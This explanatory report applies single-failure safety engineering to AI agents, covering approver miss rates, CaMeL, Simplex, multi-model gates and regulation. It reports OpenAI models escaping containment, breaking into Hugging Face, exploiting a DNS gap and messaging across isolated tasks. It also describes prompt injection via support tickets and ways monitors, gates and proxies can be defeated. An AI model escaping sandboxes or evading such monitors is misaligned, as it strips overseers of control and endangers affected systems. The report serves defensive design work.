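Anthropic has published the most direct measurement of how often human approvers miss dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, a miss rate of 86.4%. Anthropic's automated classifier for screening commands blocked 937 of the same commands, a miss rate of 11.0%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

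Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers had no data of their own at risk, so people guarding their company's database might do better. They would have to do far better to be comparable with the gates in Yang's tests, most of which missed between 10% and 14% of harmful actions.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands deserved refusal. Testing reviewers with planted commands avoids this ambiguity because the experimenter knows which commands should be refused.

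The same ambiguity affects *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust does, but they could not measure the code's quality, and the agents may have improved. The rise in approvals could also explain some of the drop in comments, since reviewers have less to say about code they approve.

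Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels, some of which they were told came from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis which found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%.

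*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine recruited online workers with little stake in the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy and the general public. People followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both they rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice can be just as dangerous when the person is an approver, since the database is lost if they allow a command that the judge correctly recommended refusing.

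### Do people and models miss the same things?

The case for keeping human approvers is that they know things the models do not. An administrator may remember that the finance team started using the "old test system" last month, a fact that isn't in any file the agent can read. People also seem to exercise more judgement when reviewing plans than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and 3% of its requests to run single commands, although many of those rejections may reflect preference rather than danger. Anthropic has moved most users to the classifier but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

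If people's errors differ from models' errors, even an unreliable reviewer could be valuable. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough test of this. The company reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
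| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the errors were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands. Both missed 110, and complete overlap would have been 116, so the result is about 60% of the way from independence to complete overlap. The correlation is only 0.09, but with miss rates as different as 86% and 11% it could not have been higher than 0.14. Comparing it with the median of 0.43 for pairs of judges in Yang's test therefore makes the testers' errors look more independent than they were.

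Adding the testers to the classifier would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 expected from their overall refusal rate. This is one experiment, and its most important result rests on very few cases. The testers also worked in an unfamiliar environment, without the local knowledge that is the main argument for a human approver. The result is a reason to measure what a company's own administrators add instead of assuming that they add much.

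### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of counting people as a safeguard in a safety analysis without testing them in the conditions they will face. The aircraft had a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

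The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unintended activation and immediately act to counter it. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A more serious classification would have required an FMEA and a fault tree, which could have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

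Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the simulator only moved the tail surface as MCAS would have, without simulating the sensor failure behind the movement. On the accident flights, that failure also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the pilots facing this combination did not immediately carry out the expected procedure, and that Boeing had never evaluated its effect on pilots.

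The assumed response time was also doubtful. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* notes that federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing was not required to share this finding with the Federal Aviation Administration, and did not. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the flight before it crashed, and that crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what to do. The committee credits a third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, with recognising the problem.

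One faulty sensor therefore both started the dangerous action and distracted the pilots who were supposed to stop it. Under a single-failure criterion, the pilots' delay would count as a consequential failure. The planned remedy relied less on the pilots. MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and otherwise could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved (Shepardson, 2019).

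A company running agents could repeat Boeing's mistake by testing its approvers on one harmful command at a time. A broken tool that leads an agent to propose such a command might also fill the approver's screen with error messages, so the test should include those messages.

### When nuclear regulators credit an operator

Nuclear regulators allow a safety analysis to rely on an operator's action only if there is evidence that the operator can perform it. NRC guidance for reviewers (2016) starts by comparing the time available for the action with the time required. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. The time required covers everything the operator must do, including noticing the alarm, working out the cause, choosing a procedure and walking to the equipment.

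```
Time available  >  time required + margin
```

One acceptable margin is the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single credible error. Suppose the core needs extra water within 40 minutes, the operators take 12 minutes to supply it, and correcting their worst credible error would take another 10. The action passes because the total of 22 minutes is less than 40. But the gap between the 40 minutes available and the 12 needed is under 30 minutes, so the NRC would examine the claim more closely.

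Designers can sometimes give operators the time they need to act. An NRC notice describes a plant where operators had to complete more than 10 manual steps to keep emergency cooling water flowing after an alarm showed that a tank was running low. The alarm level was chosen to leave them a certain amount of time for those steps. Where people cannot act soon enough, the equipment has to act automatically. The American industry standard on response times, summarised in the GlobalSpec catalogue, gives criteria for deciding which actions must be automatic.

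The estimate must be based on only the minimum crew and the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work in that accident. People who did not produce the estimate should check it. Every crew at an existing plant then performs the action in real time on a full simulator, and each crew's time, plus the margin, must be less than the time available. The owner must also monitor the operators' ability to perform the action for as long as the analysis depends on it. If the operators cannot perform it reliably, the NRC guidance recommends considering automation.

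For AI agents, the time a person has to respond depends on when they act. If the agent must wait for approval, the time for each command is limited mainly by the length of the queue. If the agent acts freely and the person can only interrupt, they have only as long as the damage takes, which may be less than a second when deleting a table. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can work for a mistake that develops over several minutes, but no analyst could count it as a safeguard against a quick deletion.

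A company could adapt the simulator test by planting harmful commands in each approver's normal queue and setting its software never to run them. An approver would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted commands to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. The company should plant the commands in both long and short sessions, because performance fell so far in Anthropic's experiment, and repeat the test as the work changes.

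### Compromised approvers and two-person rules

Planted commands measure honest mistakes, but an approver can also be a compromised component. An attacker might deceive them, for example by hiding instructions in a support ticket that lead the agent to give a plausible reason for a deletion. Someone might threaten them, or they might want to harm the company. In each case, the analyst assumes the approver may do anything their permissions allow.

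Like a compromised monitor, an approver who can only approve or refuse cannot cause harm by approving unless the agent proposes something harmful. The analyst already assumes that the agent will, so the approver is a cut set of size one if no other working safeguard would stop the proposal. Refusing can also cause harm, as when an approver blocks the remaining steps of a half-finished database move.

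A two-person rule requires two authorised people to agree before an action goes ahead. Armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and banks use them for vaults. In an AI deployment, the software has to enforce the rule with separate accounts and prevent either person from changing the rule or taking over the other's account. If one administrator can reset the other's password, they can give both approvals.

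The rule protects against one coerced or malicious person, but one false sentence in an AI summary can deceive both reviewers who read it, so they belong to a common-cause group for that event. If half of each reviewer's misses come from false summaries that mislead both, adding the second reviewer only roughly halves the miss rate, as in the earlier beta-factor example. The NRC used similar reasoning when it rejected a uranium transfer that relied only on two operators' samples.

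A company could separate the reviewers by having one read the full script while the other checks the database to see what the script would delete. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's decision or the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that people rely less on AI advice when they must decide before seeing it. Without such a procedure, each reviewer may leave the checking to the other, as the agents did in teams.

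Two inattentive people make a poor safeguard, even if they have separate information. If each missed 86.4% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their errors were independent, about 75% of dangerous commands would still get past both.

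## Which designs could pass, and how would a developer show it?

A second reviewer or judge makes a harmful command less likely to get through, but one that gets through can still do everything the agent's credentials allow. The designs most likely to meet the criterion limit those credentials. Their designers assume that the model is compromised and will eventually attempt the worst action available to it, so they restrict what that action can be.

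### Limiting what a compromised model can do

The basic measure is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. An agent that answers questions about customers only needs to read the database, so its account should not have permission to delete anything. Without that permission, the agent cannot delete data through that account by mistake, whereas a better model would only make such a mistake rarer.

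Isolation keeps a failure in one part of the deployment from reaching others. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, survey attacks and defences at five boundaries between an agent and its users, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. They classify each attack by the boundary where isolation first fails. They find that recent defences, despite their many names, share the idea that the system's structure should enforce its boundaries, not instructions in a prompt.

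Separate credentials limit what a thief can do with one stolen password. The agent, the gate and the backup job should each have its own account, and no single administrator should be able to reset all three.

Developers can also make some harmful actions reversible. If a "delete" command moves a table to a holding area for a week, people and slower checks have time to catch a mistake. The delay helps only if somebody looks during that week and the agent cannot empty the holding area itself.

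Gates should block when a monitor's output is missing, late or unreadable, for the reasons given earlier. The company also needs a way to halt the agent that does not depend on the agent, its orchestrating software or the gate. For example, it could revoke the agent's database password from another account, so that the database rejects new commands whatever the agent does. A stop button that sends the agent a message is not enough, because it relies on the agent to stop itself.

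These measures shift trust from the model to ordinary software, so each design below adds a component that can also fail.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a defence against prompt injection. It separates the user's instructions, which it treats as trusted, from everything the agent reads while working. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

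1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the data, and writes a short program to carry it out.
2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and must return a value of a set type, such as a date or a list of numbers.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything it computes from that value.
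5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy and runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to remove the test accounts listed in a support ticket. The privileged model might write:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(812)
accounts = quarantined_model("List the account numbers", ticket)
delete_rows("test_accounts", accounts)
```

If the ticket contains a hidden instruction to delete the main customer table, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can only return account numbers. The privileged model chose the tool and the table before any model read the ticket. The hidden instruction could still make the quarantined model return the wrong numbers, so the policy has to limit which rows the agent may delete using values from a ticket.

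CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add steps to the program, and that no value can reach a tool call the policy bars it from. This holds even if both models are easy to trick, provided that the user's request is honest, the interpreter has no relevant bugs and the policy covers the harm in question. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks used to test prompt injection, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks are hard to do this way because the right plan depends on the contents of the data, as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email.

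The interpreter and its policy are the new single point of failure. If the privileged model makes a mistake, or its training data was poisoned, it can write a program that deletes the main table, and only the policy can then block the deletion.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers had a similar problem with complex software that performs well but can't be fully verified. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one and uses a decision module to choose between them.

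Engineers first work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the decision module predicts the state it would produce. The command runs if that state is inside the region; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. If the system starts inside the region, every permitted command leaves it there, so safety does not depend on the complex controller.

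*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states the general principle that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the architecture must include another that compensates. One example is a "guard" that makes strongly assured checks while the system runs. Nuclear plants use such guards to keep pressure and temperature within limits, which is easier than modelling everything that happens in the core.

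For the database, the recoverable region could be the states in which a working backup exists that the agent cannot reach. Before each destructive command, the decision module would check that the newest backup had passed a restore test. The simple controller would be a script that suspends the agent and restores the data. Neither would have to analyse the agent's reasons. But some actions have no recoverable region once they are done. If the agent were about to email a customer's records to a stranger, for example, the decision module would have to detect the harm before the email was sent.

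Once the complex controller has made a mistake, the loss follows if the decision module fails to switch to the simple controller or the simple controller doesn't work. One false reading can also defeat the design if it misleads both the complex controller and the decision module, as a faulty sensor misled both the software and the pilots on the 737 MAX.

### Contracts between three layers

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrange safeguards by when the information each one needs becomes available. Their example is a care-home robot with three rooms to visit. A user layer checks the robot's plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules, and would reject a plan to enter a room during rest hours. An operational layer then checks the plan against the surroundings and removes a room where a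 clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer limits its speed and the force of its arm.

Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, it delivers its guarantee with a certain probability, and that guarantee is the assumption of the layer below. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a design with fewer than three separately certified stages must leave one kind of safety unchecked or rebuild the three stages inside a single component. They also derive a lower limit on the chance that the whole system is safe:

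```
P(safe)  ≥  p_U + p_O + p_F - 2

p_U, p_O, p_F = chance that each layer's guarantee holds
With each at 0.99:   P(safe) ≥ 0.97
```

This limit holds however the failures are related, which is an advantage over multiplying miss rates. But the result is lower than the figure for any one layer, because the layers check different things and all three guarantees have to hold. If the operational layer lets the robot into the wrong room, limiting the force of its arm doesn't correct that. Under the single-failure criterion, each layer is a single point of failure for its own kind of hazard, so the designer would need a second safeguard inside each one.

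A tighter limit in the paper adds the chances that each pair of layers fails together. As printed, it is wrong when all three layers can fail together. Suppose all three run on one model, and its flaws make them fail together 10% of the time but never separately. The system is then safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.7 + 0.3, or 100%. Subtracting the chance that all three fail together corrects the formula.

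Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well for language models, because standard sampling theory assumes independent cases and each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps. Their architecture also covers only single agents.

### Approval by different models

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a gate for cloud systems that allows a change only when a panel of different models approves it. The agent submits the proposed change with supporting evidence. Software selects two, four or seven validators, depending on the risk, from different model families and assigns them different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. The validators run in sealed environments, cannot change anything and sign their votes. Some roles have a veto. Before making the change, the gate independently determines which validators should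 have voted and checks the signatures.

He and Yu prove that no change can happen unless the right panel has cast valid signed votes on that exact change. The proof assumes that every change passes through the gate, that the gate works and that nobody has stolen its keys or altered the register of validators. They point out that the proof does not show that an approved change is safe. They wrote 500 scenarios to measure the safety of approved changes. In a typical unsafe scenario, an agent deletes old files from a volume that holds the only usable copy of a database.

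| Who approves | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel of different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than an agent checking its own work. The mixed panel's 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials (120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times). The result depends on how differently the validators fail. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated failures, the rate rose to 8.4%.

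The gate and the trusted software around it are the new single point of failure. That software collects the system information that each validator reads, and all the validators reach their models through one proxy server. A compromised proxy could return an approval to every validator, and the gate would accept all the signatures as valid.

### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

After two failures, OpenAI recently applied several of these principles to the training of its own models. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, its models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models used a single shared internal service, meant for fetching software packages, both to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents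 that were supposed to be isolated from one another.

On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. In a single-failure analysis, the DNS gap is an undetected failure that the analyst should have assumed from the start, and the broken shutdown is the single failure added to it.

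OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the revised safeguards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. After the DNS incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers. Monitors cover all activity by these models, and work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet.

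OpenAI stops jobs through a central system called Control Room. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps. A monitor sends Control Room the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay arises because that software briefly stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all such requests by default.

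The published descriptions are enough for a rough single-failure analysis, where the unacceptable outcome is a model acting freely on the internet.

| Single failure | What remains |
|---|---|
| A model escapes its virtual machine | The network boundary and the monitors |
| One DNS setting is wrong | The second independent block and the monitors |
| The monitors miss an escape attempt | The three barriers, but Control Room receives no instruction to stop |
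| Control Room goes down | Output stops |
| The software that runs the models fails to check permissions | The barriers and the alerts, but no central stop |

On paper, some protection remains after each failure, but the barriers are not very reliable against strong models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its strongest models to attack the containment, they escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training but, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes, did not claim they were impossible to breach. A flaw in the permission check could also disable the central stop for many jobs at once. Halting a model's output does not undo commands it has already sent or stop a program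 it has already started.

Once employees begin to use a model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so the company relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. With the barriers gone, fewer other things have to fail before a mistake by the model causes harm.

### The database example, redesigned

The database deployment failed the criterion because of two cut sets with one member each, a compromised tool server (T) and a faulty gate configuration (G). The other two combined a gap in the rule layer (R) with either a miss by the judge (J) or a wrong approval by the person (H). The company could redesign it as follows:

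- Once a day, a backup job at a second provider makes a full copy of the database, and every hour it saves the changes since then. Its credential can read the database and add copies, but it can't alter or delete them. The provider locks each copy for 30 days, even against the account's owner.
- A program in the backup account restores the newest copy to a spare machine every day and compares its totals with the live database. An alarm sounds if no report of success arrives.
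- The tool server loses its access to the backups and its permission to delete permanently. It can only move tables to a holding area, which a separate job empties after a week.
- Different administrators run the two accounts, with separate logins.

Let B stand for the loss of every usable copy. Losing the data for good now requires B as well as one of the old cut sets:

```
Before:   {T}      {G}      {R, J}      {R, H}
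After:    {T, B}   {G, B}   {R, J, B}   {R, H, B}
```

No set has a single member, so the design passes. It would still pass if the rule layer had an undetected gap, because the smallest sets would have two members. T remains on the list because a compromised tool server could overwrite every row even without permission to delete. If nobody tested the copies, the analyst would have to assume B, and {T} and {G} would return.

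The next step is to go through the component list again, looking for anything that can reach both the live data and the copies.

| Single failure | What saves the data |
|---|---|
| Orchestrating software sends a deletion past the gates | The holding area and the copies |
| Attacker controls the tool server or its credential | The copies |
| Rule layer, judge or person lets a deletion through | The other checks, the holding area and the copies |
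| Gate configuration exempts a deletion from the checks | The holding area and the copies |
| Backup job writes empty files | Older copies, and the live database behind its gates |
| Backup administrator closes the account | The live database behind its gates |
| Restore test reports success without running | The live database and the copies, though a later fault in the copies could stay hidden |
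| Malicious update to a library that the tool server and backup job share | Older copies, which the backup job cannot alter |
| Attacker controls a login system that both accounts accept | Possibly nothing |

The last row shows why the two accounts need separate logins. If the company connected both to its usual staff login for convenience, it would create a new cut set of size one, even though the diagram would not change. A restore report could also be false, so a person should occasionally restore a copy by hand.

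The redesign does not protect against slow corruption. If the agent wrote wrong values for six weeks before anybody noticed, every copy from the past 30 days would contain some of them. The company would need to keep some copies longer, or treat slow corruption as a separate unacceptable outcome with its own checks.

This leaves the judge, the rule layer and the approver unchanged, so it is cheaper than trying to make any of them nearly perfect. But it has drawbacks. Thirty daily copies of a one-terabyte database take up 30 terabytes, plus space for the hourly changes. The company also pays for a spare machine, a second provider and a second administrator's time. Restoring a backup may interrupt service for hours and lose up to an hour of orders, so the definition of an unacceptable outcome has to allow for that. Locked copies may conflict with a duty to erase a customer's data promptly.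 The agent can also no longer delete old backups to free space, a task that contributed to the Monday accident described earlier.

### Arguing that the design passes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. Making a case about one deployment's permissions is a smaller task than making one about everything a new model might do.

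For the database, the outline might be:

```
Claim: no single listed failure loses the database for good
|-- The list includes every component and shared cause that matters
|     evidence: inventory, STPA, outside review
|-- Each listed failure leaves the live data or a usable copy
|     evidence: the cut sets, a planned fault for every entry
|-- Hidden faults come to light quickly
|     evidence: daily restore tests, alarms for missing reports
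|-- The claim stays true while the deployment runs
      evidence: version records, re-testing, limits on outages
```

The first branch needs the most scrutiny. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not deal properly with a hazard, and cite the 737 MAX as an example. A reviewer of the database case should therefore spend more time looking for missing rows, like the shared login, than rechecking the existing ones. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise the AI safety frameworks they examined for relying on adjustments to the model and on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

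For the second branch, the developer plans at least one fault for each entry on the list and introduces these faults in a replica of the deployment. In earlier experiments, incomplete messages often caused silent failures, so the plan should include plausible wrong answers as well as crashes.

| Component | Planned fault | The deployment passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | It stops, or answers an hour late | The gate stays closed |
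| Judge | A program that approves everything replaces it | The rule layer blocks the deletion, or a restore recovers the data |
| Tool server | A tester gets its credential and tries to destroy everything | The copies survive and a restore succeeds |
| Backup job | It writes empty files | An alarm sounds within a day |
| Halt switch | Somebody uses it halfway through a database move | The old database still works, or a rollback restores it |

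To test what happens when the judge is compromised, a developer can replace it with a program that approves everything. A test with the normal judge would show only how it usually behaves. The attack with the tool server's credential tests permissions. If the backup provider refuses to delete a copy once, it should refuse every time until somebody changes the permissions, so a few careful attempts are good evidence. Claims about how often a model makes a mistake need far more attempts.

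### The rule of three

Suppose a developer gives two safeguards n harmful commands and they never both miss the same one. This doesn't show that the joint miss rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 - p)^n. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate so high that it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time:

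```
(1 - p)^n        =  0.05
n × ln(1 - p)    =  ln(0.05)  ≈  -3
p                ≈  3 / n       (for small p, ln(1 - p) ≈ -p)
```

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300 trials without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one joint failure occurs, the second figure rises to about 47,000. Even a perfect record on the 120 different unsafe scenarios that He and Yu used would have shown only that the rate was below about 2.5%.

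The developer can save work by testing the second safeguard only on commands that the first one misses, since both can fail only on those. If the rule layer can screen 30,000 commands quickly and misses 1 in 100, the judge or the person needs to see only the 300 that got through. The commands have to differ in substance, because 30,000 rewordings of 100 commands may be worth little more than 100 trials.

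The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble normal use, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. Suppose one wording in 50,000 gets past both safeguards. A developer who tries 30,000 random wordings will more likely than not find none that do. An attacker with access to the same safeguards can keep trying until one works, then use it every time. As Yang notes, somebody who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Against such an attacker, the developer has to rely on permissions and copies that no wording can affect.

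### When a model changes

A test result applies to the version the developer tested. In Yang's study, one judge's version changed without notice. Yang had requested that judge by a general name instead of a dated version name. The substitutions were concentrated in one of the three sets of cases and overturned a rule that Yang had fixed in advance for the analysis. For GPT-5.5, Yang used older stored answers with no record of the version or date, so nobody could check whether the same thing had happened.

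A company should therefore request a dated version where the provider offers one, record which version answers each call, and have the gate block the command if that version differs from the one tested. It should also run a fixed set of harmful commands through the judge every day, in case the provider's label is wrong. If a judge normally misses 30 of 300 such commands and one day misses 60, the increase is very unlikely to be chance. Without these checks, a decline in the judge could go undetected, and the analyst has to assume that this failure has occurred.

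After an update, the developer must repeat every test that depends on the model's behaviour, including tests for failures that it and other safeguards both miss. Bensalem and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their architecture, where the contracts remain valid after a change of model but the probabilities must be estimated again. The developer needs to repeat permission tests only when the permissions or the software that enforces them change, so a design that relies mainly on permissions needs less retesting.

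### Running without a monitor

Monitors also go down, and the company needs to decide in advance how long the agent may keep working without one. The company should first check whether the deployment still meets the criterion. With the judge down, {R, J, B} in the redesigned example shrinks to {R, B}, which still has two members. But if the rule layer may also have an undetected gap, only {B} is left. The agent should then immediately lose its permission to change data, though it could still read data.

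If the criterion still holds, the company can set a limit from the extra risk it will accept:

```
Longest outage  =  accepted extra risk / (daily risk without the monitor - normal daily risk)
```

Suppose the agent proposes one destructive command a day, the rule layer misses 1 in 100 of them, and the judge independently misses 1 in 10. The chance of losing the live database is then 1 in 1,000 per day normally and 1 in 100 per day without the judge. If the company accepts an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 for each outage, the agent can run without the judge for at most 0.001 / (0.01 - 0.001), or 0.11 days, about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The company also needs to limit the total time without the judge each year, because many short outages could add up to a large risk.

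The limit can start only when somebody notices the outage. A monitor that fails silently stays down, on average, for half the time between tests. If it fails about once every 100 days, it will be down about 3.5% of the time with weekly tests and about 0.02% with hourly tests.

OpenAI's rules include two comparable limits. Frontier research models are not allowed to produce any output while Control Room is unavailable. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI also halts a process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. The second limit applies when the monitor is working, so it doesn't specify how long a model may run when the monitor is down.

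## Should the criterion be required?

OpenAI wrote its own shutdown limits and can relax them at will. A regulator could instead require a single-failure criterion, at least for the most dangerous AI deployments. American nuclear regulators have enforced one since 1971 and have debated whether to replace it for more than twenty years.

### What the rules require now

No major AI rule requires the criterion. The closest is Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. The article separately requires resilience against attackers.

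Article 15 is binding law, but its duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The high-risk list includes recruitment, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure, so it would usually exclude an agent that maintains an ordinary company's customer database. For systems on the list, "as resilient as possible" does not specify which failures a design must survive. A developer with one monitor could argue that a second would cost too much, and an inspector could not settle the argument by examining the design.

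Article 14 comes closer to requiring redundancy, but only for one use. When an AI system identifies a person remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

European standards bodies are also writing technical standards for the Act. A developer who follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, so a standard could introduce a single-failure test in Europe without a new law.

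The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Signatories identify severe risks, decide in advance how much of each they will accept, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. These steps concern the model, and a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model generally has no duties under the code. The code therefore doesn't require anyone to examine that company's passwords, gates and backups.

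In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint advice specifically about AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that organisations also consider alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes, because these may carry less risk. The American agency CISA (2026) lists restricted access, layered defences, strong identity management, threat modelling and continuous monitoring among the main recommendations.

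This guidance is not binding. An operator of the original database deployment who followed it would probably have noticed that the tool server's credential was too powerful. The operator could still have missed the configuration file that controlled two checks at once, because the deployment already had layers and human oversight.

| Text | Binding? | What it lacks compared with a single-failure rule |
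|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems once its duties apply | A list of failures that the system must survive |
| EU code of practice | No, though it supports binding duties | Any analysis of the deployment around the model |
| Six agencies' guidance | No | A test of what happens when one layer fails |

### Checking a design without failure rates

The best argument for a compulsory criterion is that an inspector can enforce it without failure rates, which nobody has for most AI components. Measured rates vary with the task, the model version and how researchers count escalations, so a developer who wants a low rate has many ways to get one. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 harmful commands. A developer who treats them as independent reports a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. An auditor who assumes that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a common cause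 gets about 1 in 925 from the same test results. The two could take months to agree on a rate, but only an afternoon to check whether the agent's account has permission to delete the backups.

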